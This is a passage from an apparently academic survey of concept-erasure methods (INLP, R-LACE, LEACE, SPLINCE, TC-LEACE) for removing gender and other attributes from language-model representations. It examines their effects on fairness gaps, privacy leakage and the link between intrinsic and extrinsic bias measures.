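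De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". The gaps narrowed and overall accuracy hardly changed, but large gaps remained in some occupations. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, classifiers could still predict gender from the remaining text with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy. "Husband", "mother" and "women" were among the most predictive words. So many ordinary words correlate with gender that deleting them all would be impractical, which is a good reason to try changing the representation instead.

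Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on the 393,423 biographies that were still online. They represented each biography by its words, by the sum of its FastText word vectors, or by a vector from the language model BERT. After erasing gender, they retrained the linear classifier that predicts the profession. The gap in the table is the root mean square of the gaps for all 28 professions. The last two rows give the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women.

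| | Words | FastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before | 78.2% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| Accuracy, after | 80.1% | 73.0% | 75.2% |
| True-positive-rate gap, before | 0.203 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| True-positive-rate gap, after | 0.124 | 0.089 | 0.095 |
| Correlation with share of women, before | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.883 |
| Correlation with share of women, after | 0.670 | 0.425 | 0.470 |

INLP cut the gap by about half for FastText and BERT but lowered accuracy by between five and six points. For the bag-of-words representation, the gap fell by 39% and accuracy rose slightly. With word vectors, De-Arteaga and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.71 between the gap and the share of women after removing names and pronouns. INLP reduced that correlation to 0.425 without removing those words.

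Some loss of accuracy is probably unavoidable. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove that a method can in principle remove an attribute completely and keep everything else, but the proof assumes that the rest is statistically independent of the attribute. Profession and gender are not independent in these biographies, so a representation that reveals that someone is a surgeon also reveals that the person is probably a man.

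In an experiment with tweets, INLP reduced accuracy more when this kind of correlation was stronger. Ravfogel and colleagues used DeepMoji, the emoji-trained encoder from the earlier probing experiments, to predict whether a tweet was positive, and used INLP to erase the author's dialect. When each dialect made up half of the positive tweets, INLP narrowed the gap from 0.19 to 0.16 and accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the positive tweets were in African-American English, the gap fell from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy dropped from 84% to 67%. Some of the original 84% presumably came from using dialect as a clue, and a fair classifier should lose that part. But 67% is well below the 76% achieved before INLP when the dialects were balanced, so INLP seems to have removed information about sentiment as well.

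### Hidden attributes and unequal errors

Ravfogel and colleagues warn that hiding an attribute from a classifier does not guarantee equal error rates. Suppose a dataset contains 100 women, of whom 10 are surgeons, and 100 men, of whom 30 are surgeons. If the representations carried no information about gender, the classifier would have to label about the same share of each group as surgeons, say 20 women and 20 men. At best it would recognise all 10 female surgeons but only 20 of the 30 male ones, for true-positive rates of 100% and 67%. In practice, the true-positive-rate gap did shrink when INLP hid gender, but this was an observed correlation that the method does not guarantee.

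They also warn that an attribute can be hidden in a dataset as a whole and still be visible within one profession. For example, suppose each representation is a single number, which is 1 for female nurses and male surgeons and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons, with equal numbers of people in all four groups. Half of the women and half of the men have each value, so the number can't be used to predict gender across the dataset, but it can be used to identify the gender of every nurse. This matters for the true-positive-rate gap, which compares women and men in the same profession.

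The remedy is to train the classifier in each round on people from one randomly chosen profession instead of on the whole dataset. Over many rounds, INLP removes directions that reveal gender among nurses, among surgeons and so on. The figures for biographies and tweets come from this refined version. Researchers were still studying leakage within classes in 2026.

The method also requires training data that resemble the people the system will later be used on. The classifier that receives the projected representations must be linear, since a nonlinear one could recover the attribute.

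### Erasing a property to see whether a model uses it

The same projection can also test what a model relies on. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to erase one grammatical property at a time from BERT's final representations and measured how often the model still predicted the right word.

A drop in accuracy could simply mean that the projection had damaged the representation, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives the probe's accuracy, then the accuracy of always guessing the same answer. BERT starts at about 94% accuracy because it could see the word it had to predict.

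| Erased property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (constant guess) | Word prediction, random directions removed | Word prediction, property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 92.6% | 83.1% |
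| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Coarse part of speech is the clearest example of a property BERT uses. Removing 264 random directions lowered its word-prediction accuracy by about 4 points, while removing the 264 that indicate part of speech lowered it by 32. When the word to be predicted was hidden, removing part of speech made BERT put content words where function words belonged, for example "rotate" in place of "and". A probe easily detected phrase boundaries, but BERT predicted words slightly better without them. One earlier objection to probing was that probe accuracy did not correlate with importance to the task. That correlation (0.085) was calculated from just these six properties, so the phrase boundaries are more convincing evidence that a probe can detect information the task doesn't depend on.

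A second control tested whether INLP had removed anything besides the chosen property. Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct label back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse part of speech, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, where INLP had removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's representations and so left very little information of any kind.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these tests and compared INLP with mean projection. For each class, mean projection removes one direction, the difference between the average representation of that class and the average of all the others. It doesn't require training a classifier. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words.

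| Erased property | INLP | Random, same number as INLP | Mean projection | Random, same number as mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones in two of the three cases. This is only weak evidence that BERT makes no particular use of these properties, because INLP needed 779 projections to erase grammatical relations, and removing 779 random directions is enough to wipe out a 768-dimensional space completely. Mean projection removed only 41 directions for the same property, and this did more damage than removing random ones, as expected. LEACE, a 2023 method that computes an exact linear erasure in one step, gave similar results. Dobrzeniecka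 and colleagues recommend both methods over INLP, which they found was still popular among researchers who did not mention the alternatives.

These experiments all concern grammar, but their lesson applies to gender too. INLP used 300 classifiers in succession to erase gender from BERT's representations of the biographies, and the true-positive-rate gap halved. That suggests the profession classifier had been using gender. To be confident, a researcher would also need to know how removing 300 random directions changes the gap.

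Later layers can also rebuild a property that was erased partway through a network. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it, losing only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. A model might rebuild gender in the same way from whatever correlates with it.

### What projection does to a dataset

INLP was designed to stop a classifier from using an attribute. It might also be used to clean a dataset before publication, for example by projecting gender out of word vectors or applicants' records. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, shows that this can add information about the attribute to the data instead of removing it.

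Johansson's proof concerns mean projection with two groups, which gives both groups exactly the same average. Suppose that after projection, one coordinate has the values 3 and 7 for two women, and the men's average is 5. If we set aside the woman with the value 7, we can guess her gender by checking whether she is closer to the men's average or to that of the remaining women. The only remaining woman has the value 3, and 7 is closer to 5 than to 3, so the guess is "man". The guess for the other woman is also "man", because 3 is closer to 5 than to 7. Johansson proves that the guess is always wrong, except when a person's representation coincides exactly with the average. Anyone can reverse the answers of a classifier that is always wrong, so it is as informative as one that is always right.

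He found the same tendency in experiments with INLP on product reviews labelled as positive or negative. After a few rounds, classifiers trained on part of the projected data did worse than chance on the rest, and with a simple word-count representation their accuracy fell almost to zero. Reviews tended to lie next to reviews with the opposite label. An anti-clustering algorithm, which forms groups whose members are as unlike each other as possible, often reconstructed the original labels perfectly, and could do so even for random data that had contained no label information before the projection. The measured overall difference between the two groups kept falling with each round, so someone checking only group statistics would have thought the projection was working.

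Recovering the gender labels was easiest when the representations had more dimensions than the dataset had examples. A vocabulary of 150,000 words with a few hundred numbers each should therefore be much less vulnerable than the records of a few hundred job applicants. An employer runs this risk if it projects gender out of all its applicants' records, deletes the gender column and releases the result, because others may be able to rebuild that column from the projected records. The risk does not arise when a developer learns the projection from one set of people and applies it to others, as Ravfogel and colleagues did with their test biographies.

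## LEACE: exact linear erasure and its limits

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) used 300 classifiers in succession to hide gender in BERT's representations of biographies, and each direction it removed may also have carried useful information. In *LEACE* (short for "least-squares concept erasure"), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that removing one direction is enough when an attribute has two values, and gave a formula for erasing the attribute without training a classifier. The "perfect" erasure in the paper's subtitle is perfect only against linear classifiers and on the data used to fit the formula. The protection it gives depends on who tries to recover the attribute and what else they know.

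### One direction instead of a hundred

A year earlier, *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) had already suggested that INLP removes far too much. It treats erasure as a game between two players. One chooses the weights of a linear classifier to predict gender as well as possible, and the other chooses a projection, which can remove only a fixed number of directions, to make the classifier's loss as large as possible. INLP instead removes whichever direction its current classifier uses, though removing a different one may do more to stop later classifiers from predicting gender.

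Projections are hard to search step by step, because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. The researchers therefore also let the second player choose these averages, and found that the result came close to a true projection. They call this relaxed version R-LACE. The table shows their results for BERT's representations of the biographies. Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time.

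| Method | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |

R-LACE hid gender from linear classifiers by removing a single direction, and profession accuracy stayed seven points higher than with INLP. This counts against the idea that a linear method must remove many gender directions. But hiding gender did not always make decisions fairer. In a BERT model fine-tuned to predict professions, R-LACE cut gender accuracy from 96.9% to 54.6%, but the true-positive-rate gap fell only from 0.123 to 0.117.

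### Why equal averages are enough

Belrose and colleagues explain why one direction can suffice. They prove that four statements about representations x and an attribute z are equivalent:

- No linear classifier predicts z better than a constant guess (linear guardedness).
- Every group has the same mean representation.
- Every entry of x has zero covariance with z, meaning that the two have no linear association.
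- Every linear score has the same average in every group.

Two groups have one difference between their means, so an eraser has to remove only that direction. For k groups, it has to remove at most k − 1 directions.

If women and men have the same mean representation μ, no linear predictor can predict gender with less error than the best constant guess, under standard measures of error such as the logistic loss. A linear predictor gives a person with representation x the score w · x + b, so both groups have the average score w · μ + b. These measures of error are convex, so the average error within each group is at least as large as the error of the average score. Replacing every score with w · μ + b, which is a constant guess, therefore can't increase the error in either group.

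The converse uses the logistic loss. Let z be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let p be the share of women. The best constant guess gives everyone the probability p. If no linear predictor does better, a small change to the weights can't reduce the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights must be zero:

average of (p − z) x = p × (overall mean − women's mean) = 0

The women's mean and the men's mean must therefore both equal the overall mean. The statement about covariance follows because the covariance between z and an entry of x is p times the difference between the women's mean and the overall mean for that entry.

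Belrose and colleagues call the last of the four statements statistical parity. This condition is weaker than the fairness criterion of the same name, which compares the share of each group that receives a positive decision. Suppose four women have scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four men all score 0. Both groups average 0, but a firm that invites everyone with a score above 0.5 would invite three women and no men.

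The same cut-off identifies the gender of seven of these eight people. The theorem still holds because it applies to convex losses, and the share of wrong answers is not a convex loss. Logistic regression trained on the eight scores would give everyone a probability of 50%, so an auditor who used it as a probe would find no information about gender.

### Whiten, project, unwhiten

Many transformations make the group means equal. Replacing every representation with zeros would do it, for example. LEACE makes the smallest change, measured by the average squared distance between old and new representations, among all transformations that multiply by a matrix and add a constant. The formula is

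new x = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

where μ is the overall mean. It has three steps:

1. **Whiten.** Subtract μ and multiply by W, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix. Every direction now has variance 1, and no two directions are correlated.
2. **Project.** Use P to pick out the part of the whitened vector that correlates with the attribute. With two groups, this is the part along the line between the whitened group means.
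3. **Unwhiten.** Convert that part back to the original scale with W⁺, and subtract it from x.

As an invented example, suppose each representation has two numbers, x₁ and x₂. There are equally many women and men, the women's mean is (0.5, 0.5) and the men's is (−0.5, −0.5). Across everyone, x₁ has variance 4, x₂ has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Whitening halves x₁ and leaves x₂ alone, so the difference between the group means changes from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1). The formula then gives

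new x₁ = 0.8x₁ − 0.8x₂

new x₂ = −0.2x₁ + 0.2x₂

Whitening moves a person at (4, 0) to (2, 0). The part of the new vector along (0.5, 1) is (0.4, 0.8). Unwhitening turns this part into (0.8, 0.8), and subtracting it from the original vector gives (3.2, −0.8).

An orthogonal projection, which both INLP and R-LACE use, would remove the direction (1, 1) by subtracting the average of the two numbers from each. The same person would end up at (2, −2). Both methods move both group means to (0, 0), but they differ in how far they move people on average:

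LEACE: 2 × (0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 1) = 1.6

orthogonal projection: 2 × (0.5² × 4 + 0.5² × 1) = 2.5

LEACE makes a smaller change because it mostly uses x₂ to calculate how much to subtract, since x₁ varies a lot for reasons unrelated to gender. Earlier researchers preferred orthogonal projections because they move each point to the nearest point on a given line. But the theorem only requires removing the direction (1, 1), so the points can end up on a different line.

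INLP does worse on this example. A classifier fitted by linear regression would weight the two coordinates 1 to 4. Removing that direction leaves the women's mean at about (0.35, −0.09) and the men's at (−0.35, 0.09), so a new classifier can still tell the groups apart. A second round would remove the only remaining direction, leaving no information in the data.

The change can be even smaller if the developer knows each person's gender when applying the eraser. Subtracting (0.5, 0.5) from each woman's vector and adding it to each man's gives an average squared change of 0.5. The standard formula needs gender labels only for the people in the fitting data. It uses only means and covariances, and Belrose and colleagues found it about 100 times faster than R-LACE.

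### Gender in the biographies

Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's final representations of the biographies. Logistic regression then predicted gender no better than chance. R-LACE came close, but INLP did so only with a much larger change to the representations.

The effect of erasure on decisions depended on whether the researchers retrained the profession classifier. With a classifier apparently trained before the erasure, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the true-positive-rate gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. Retraining the classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap rose again to 0.158, reversing about two thirds of the improvement.

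A developer who inserts the eraser into an existing system should expect the smaller gap, while one who trains a new classifier on the erased data should expect the larger. The representations contain no linear information about gender in either case, so the difference must come from how the classifier uses the remaining information.

### Concept scrubbing

The same formula can test whether a model uses a property. Belrose and colleagues repeated the amnesic probing of BERT, erasing part-of-speech information from one layer at a time. With 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information. INLP damaged word prediction most at layer 6. LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, which suggests that the INLP result reflected general damage to the representations.

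Later layers can rebuild an erased property, so Belrose and colleagues developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. They fit an eraser for the first layer, apply it, pass the erased representations to the next layer, and repeat these steps through the last layer. Fitting all the erasers on the unmodified model would not work reliably, because each erasure changes what the later layers receive.

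They scrubbed part of speech from seven language models. The table shows how many bits each model needed per byte of text, so lower is better. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions and tested SAL, an earlier method that equalizes the group means with an orthogonal projection. The last column is for a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

| Model | No erasure | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
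|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on part of speech. The models probably do, but the figures overstate how much. After scrubbing with LEACE, three of the four Pythia models predicted text worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies, and losing grammatical information can't easily explain that. The erasers probably also produced representations unlike any the later layers had received during training. Removing random directions is a weak control for this, because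 they usually carry much less of the representations' variation than the part-of-speech directions do.

LEACE and SAL both remove all linear information about part of speech, yet SAL did far more damage. Belrose and colleagues conclude that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the importance of part of speech. An estimate from LEACE could be too high for the same reason. At certain layers of some models, LEACE also made the representations grow until the output was no longer a valid number, so the researchers blended it with SAL's projection where necessary.

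The LEACE paper did not scrub gender. It calls for tests on concepts much narrower than part of speech, and for checks that the model's behaviour changes in the expected way.

### Nonlinear classifiers can still recover gender

Making the class means equal doesn't stop a classifier that can use curved boundaries. In the 2022 experiments, two kinds of nonlinear classifier still recovered the gender leaning of words with over 90% accuracy after R-LACE had reduced a linear classifier to chance. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the representation, unless the method's designer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain gender in encrypted form, and an erasure method would have to break the encryption to find it.

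Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, published in July 2025, try to match the groups' whole distributions instead of only their means. They learn an orthogonal projection that minimises

average similarity of two women + average similarity of two men − 2 × average similarity of a woman and a man

Their similarity measure approaches zero as two representations move apart. With this measure, the total is zero only if women and men have exactly the same distribution, in which case no classifier of any kind could tell them apart. In practice, training reduces the total on a finite sample, but not to zero. The method worked better when the researchers first applied an orthogonal version of LEACE, because the matching step was poor at removing strong linear differences.

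On the biographies, small neural networks predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy before erasure. After LEACE and density matching cut BERT's 768 dimensions to 150, the networks' gender accuracy fell to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% of a constant guess. Profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. A milder version that kept 250 dimensions had a profession accuracy of 70.1% and narrowed the true-positive-rate gap from 0.156 to 0.106. Both versions lowered profession accuracy much more than LEACE alone, which lowered it by two points.

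The method did less well at removing dialect from representations of tweets. The networks still identified dialect with 57.2% accuracy, compared with 53.7% after KRaM, an earlier nonlinear method that also preserved more information about sentiment. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to their linear projection, which has to discard many dimensions to remove a concept that the network encodes nonlinearly.

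In October 2026, Simai and colleagues used a nonlinear eraser that lost less information about profession. They train one network to turn each representation into a new vector, and a second to reconstruct the original from that vector and the person's gender. Because the second network is given the gender, the new vector doesn't need to carry it, and a penalty discourages any statistical dependence between the vector and gender. On the biographies, classifiers could predict gender from the new vectors with about 56% accuracy and profession with 74%. The researchers' proof of complete erasure applies only to an ideal case that real training may never reach.

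### Leakage among people with the same outcome

Like INLP, LEACE can erase an attribute across the whole population but leave it detectable within one profession. It can even create a gender difference within a profession where none existed. Suppose that 10 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men are surgeons, and that a linear score averages 1 for surgeons and 0 for everyone else, whatever their gender. Women then average 0.1 and men 0.3, and LEACE has to make these averages equal. If it does so by adding 0.2 to every woman's score, female surgeons average 1.2 and male surgeons 1, so the score now partly predicts gender among surgeons.

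He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable whenever a two-valued task and a two-valued attribute are associated. If a linear classifier cannot recover the attribute from the representations across the whole population, then either it can do so within at least one class of the task, or the representations have lost their linear information about the task. This is the linear counterpart of a conflict already known to fairness researchers, between statistical parity and equal error rates. The result may also help explain why the gap in the biographies grew again when Belrose and colleagues retrained their classifier.

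The main experiment, from November 2026, concerns medical privacy. A hospital shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which would reveal past treatment. The data are 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without. This association is much stronger than the one between gender and most professions.

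He and colleagues fitted the eraser on some patients, trained attackers on others, and tested the attackers on a third group. They scored each attacker by the probability that it ranks a random image with a tube above a random image without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They also trained attackers that were given the diagnosis, and scored these only on comparisons between patients with the same diagnosis. The last column shows TC-LEACE, their own remedy.

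| | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the tube from the representation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Finding the tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

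After LEACE, an attacker could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with a score of 0.771. Two common audits would have missed this. A linear probe tested on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. An attack using only the representation scored 0.804, less than the 0.886 achievable from the true diagnosis alone.

Most of that leakage is nonlinear, since the linear attacker scored only 0.606. Some of the rest arose because the eraser and the attackers used different patients. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the images the hospital would release, a linear attacker scored 0.564 within one diagnosis and 0.530 within the other. The leakage that their proof predicts therefore does occur here, but it is fairly small. Erasure had a much larger effect on linear classifiers that detect a collapsed lung, whose score fell from 0.907 to 0.731.

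### Protecting the task during erasure

A natural response to that drawback is to specify which information the eraser must keep. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) does this with a method first called SPLICE and later SPLINCE. Like LEACE, it makes the group means equal, but it also leaves the covariance between the representation and a chosen task label unchanged. In the example with two numbers, SPLINCE would still remove the direction (1, 1), but it would choose the line onto which it projects the points based on the task.

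Holstege and colleagues also prove that the choice between LEACE and SPLINCE often makes no difference. If a developer trains a new linear classifier on the erased representations without a penalty on large weights, the classifier makes the same predictions after either method, because training compensates for the difference in where the two methods project the representations. The choice matters if training includes such a penalty or if the rest of the model stays fixed, as it usually does with a large language model.

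To test a fixed model, they erased stereotypes from the last layer of three Llama models while trying to keep information about factual gender. "Plumber" scores high as stereotypically male, and "waiter" scores high as factually male. The table shows how much a one-unit rise in each score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she", so 1 means no effect.

| Model | Stereotype, original | LEACE | SPLINCE | Fact, original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
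|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.20 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods slightly reversed the effect of stereotypes, and SPLINCE kept more of the effect of factual gender. However, the factor measuring the effect of factual gender still rose by more than half in the Llama 2 models and fell by almost a third in Llama 3. SPLINCE also sometimes failed when applied to middle layers.

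SPLINCE can't resolve the conflict that He and colleagues identified. It hides the attribute in the population as a whole and keeps the linear information about the task, so by their proof it must leak the attribute within at least one class. On the X-rays, retrained linear classifiers gave results within 0.009 of each other under SPLINCE and LEACE.

The proposed remedy, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), computes the covariance between the representation and the presence of a chest tube separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung, then uses the LEACE formula to remove both covariances. This removes at most two directions, and the hospital can apply the same transformation to every image without knowing the diagnosis. TC-LEACE deliberately keeps the part of the association that exists because most patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, so the mean representations of patients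 with and without a tube can still differ across the whole population.

TC-LEACE reduced the loss for linear detection of a collapsed lung from 0.176 to 0.042. It did not hide the tube any better, since an attacker who knew the diagnosis scored 0.767 instead of 0.771. The linear attacker did slightly better than after LEACE, probably because only 170 images in the collection show a tube without a collapsed lung, too few to estimate that direction well. When the researchers fitted TC-LEACE on the released images themselves, the linear attacker's score fell to about 0.5 within each diagnosis, as expected.

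He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, such as smiling and high cheekbones, with four image models. After LEACE, attackers who knew the task label scored between 0.860 and 0.900, and attackers who didn't know it scored about the same. Nearly all of this leakage therefore came from nonlinear information, and little of it came from the conflict between the population and its classes. TC-LEACE preserved more of the task for strongly associated pairs, but its advantage across all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

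For job applicants, the remedy would require fitting data that records each person's gender and whether they were qualified, with enough people in all four combinations. An employer that has hired few women may not have enough qualified women in its records to estimate what to remove.

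## Whether debiased representations lead to fairer decisions

Erasing gender from representations of biographies narrowed the gap between men and women in true-positive rates, but much of it came back when Belrose and colleagues retrained the classifier. This illustrates the objection that matters most to fairness researchers, that a bias measured inside a model may have little to do with harm to people. Intrinsic measures of bias assess representations, for example how close "nurse" lies to "she". Extrinsic measures assess decisions on a task, such as the share of qualified women a classifier recognises. Di Bonaventura, Nwachukwu and Stoica (2025) describe a trade-off between them in *Wanted*. Intrinsic measures don't depend on a task but are hard to quantify, while extrinsic measures are easy to quantify but apply only to their own task.

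### Word vectors and the systems built on them

Research on debiasing word vectors long assumed that less biased vectors would lead to fairer applications. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no study that had confirmed this, so they tested it on hundreds of trained models. Their intrinsic measure was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares two sets of words, such as career words and family words. For each word w it computes

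s(w) = average similarity of w to male words − average similarity of w to female words

and then

effect size = (average s of career words − average s of family words) / standard deviation of s

Suppose, with invented numbers, that s averages 0.12 for career words and −0.08 for family words, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The effect size is then 0.20 / 0.16 = 1.25, so career words are more strongly associated with men than family words are.

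The researchers trained two kinds of word vectors, word2vec and fastText, and made versions with more and less bias. One method removed up to 5% of the training text, choosing sentences that either matched or contradicted stereotypes. The other moved the vectors for pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart after training. The researchers then used each version to build a system for one of three tasks: working out whom a pronoun refers to in English, detecting hate speech in English tweets, and detecting it in Spanish tweets. They measured extrinsic bias as gaps in precision and recall, for example between hate speech aimed at women and at men.

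No correlation held across all conditions. The pronoun task showed a moderate positive correlation for word2vec embeddings and none for fastText. In English hate speech detection, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the recall gap when the researchers altered the finished vectors, but a moderate negative one when they altered the training text. In Spanish, they found no positive correlation for gender bias, and found one for bias against migrants only under narrow conditions. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise researchers to measure bias in applications directly.

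The researchers did not test methods that remove a gender direction, because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that these methods hardly change which words cluster together. The results therefore don't contradict the finding that iterative nullspace projection halved the gap in the biographies.

The word lists may also explain part of the result, since a WEAT score for mathematics and the arts has no obvious connection with a pronoun system's errors about doctors and secretaries. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with word lists taken from each task's own data. The table gives the range of correlations between WEAT and the task gaps.

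| Task | Original word lists | Matched word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns and occupations | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, by gender of target | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, by dialect associated with race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

Matching the words made a large difference on the pronoun task and little on hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that the pronoun task depends directly on which occupations the vectors link to "he" and "she", whereas a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful. They also used the matched lists to raise and lower the bias, so they altered the same words that both measures then used. The high correlations may not hold for vectors not altered in this way. Even at a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun system's accuracy score (F1) was about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences.

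Some internal changes affect behaviour. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) reports that altering gender bias in the input vectors of a small language model also changed its bias on a later task. Debiasing a representation can make behaviour fairer only if that representation helps cause the behaviour. A correlation between bias scores for the two can't establish this.

### Words about a group and service to its members

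In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue that debiasing often doesn't help the people it is meant to help. They distinguish association bias, which concerns how a model represents words for a group, from empirical fairness, which means the model works equally well for users from different groups. By this definition, the pronoun task doesn't measure fairness, because it compares sentences about women and men rather than sentences written by them.

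In their thought experiment, a program labels the words of people from the north, east, west and south as positive, negative or neutral. Everyone shares three ordinary words, one of each kind. Each group also uses another group's name as a complaint. Southerners, for example, say "northern" when they are unhappy, and northerners say "eastern". The program learns that "northern" is negative, which is a bias against northerners. Removing this association doesn't help northerners, who never use the word, and it harms southerners, because the program can no longer interpret "northern", which makes up a quarter of their words.

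Debiasing a model's representation of a group's name helps the group's members only if they use the name more often than other people or use it differently. Cabello and colleagues call this condition the In-Group Affinity Assumption and cite evidence against it. On Chinese social media, for example, the names of male pop stars are among the best clues that a writer is a young woman. Reclaimed slurs are an exception, since the group's members use them differently from other people.

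They also tested 13 language models from the BERT family and its relatives. They used three measures of how strongly each model linked occupations with "he" or "she". To measure fairness, they compared how often the model's top guess for a missing word matched the words men had chosen with how often it matched the words women had chosen (the precision gap). They published only the direction of the correlations. Calculated from their scores, ignoring which gender a model favours, the correlations between association bias and the precision gap are −0.04, −0.03 and 0.19.

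These figures are weak evidence of independence, because the models hardly differed in fairness. The largest gap between men and women was 1.63 percentage points, which left little for any bias measure to predict. The thought experiment is more convincing, but it concerns people who write the text that a system processes. In the biographies, the decision affects the person described, so an association between women and nursing could harm a woman whether or not she wrote the text.

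Cabello and colleagues also cite Shen and others, who found no correlation between how easily a classifier can recover the protected attributes of a text's author from representations and how equally a model performs for different groups. This finding is relevant to both probes and erasure.

### What harm, and to whom

These studies disagree partly because they measure harm to different people. A hate speech detector can censor the author of a harmless tweet by flagging it, or fail the target of an abusive tweet by missing it. A WEAT score doesn't distinguish between these harms.

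Blodgett and colleagues had found the same lack of clarity in the papers they surveyed, whose motivations were often vague or inconsistent. Few of the papers explained why the behaviour they measured was wrong. They recommend that researchers state which system behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why, and that they base their work on the experiences of the communities affected. Researchers who follow this advice could still study representations, but would have to justify the link between a vector and a particular harm.

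Research on explainable AI, which tries to give people reasons for a model's decisions, raises a similar problem. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) concludes that such methods strongly support fairness. It cites a study of models that predicted whether young offenders would commit another crime, where explanations showed that the models relied largely on fixed characteristics. Such explanations help an auditor find a questionable input, but the auditor still has to decide whether using it is unfair. Claims that explainable AI supports fairness were common enough that Luca Deck, Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl examined them in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2024).

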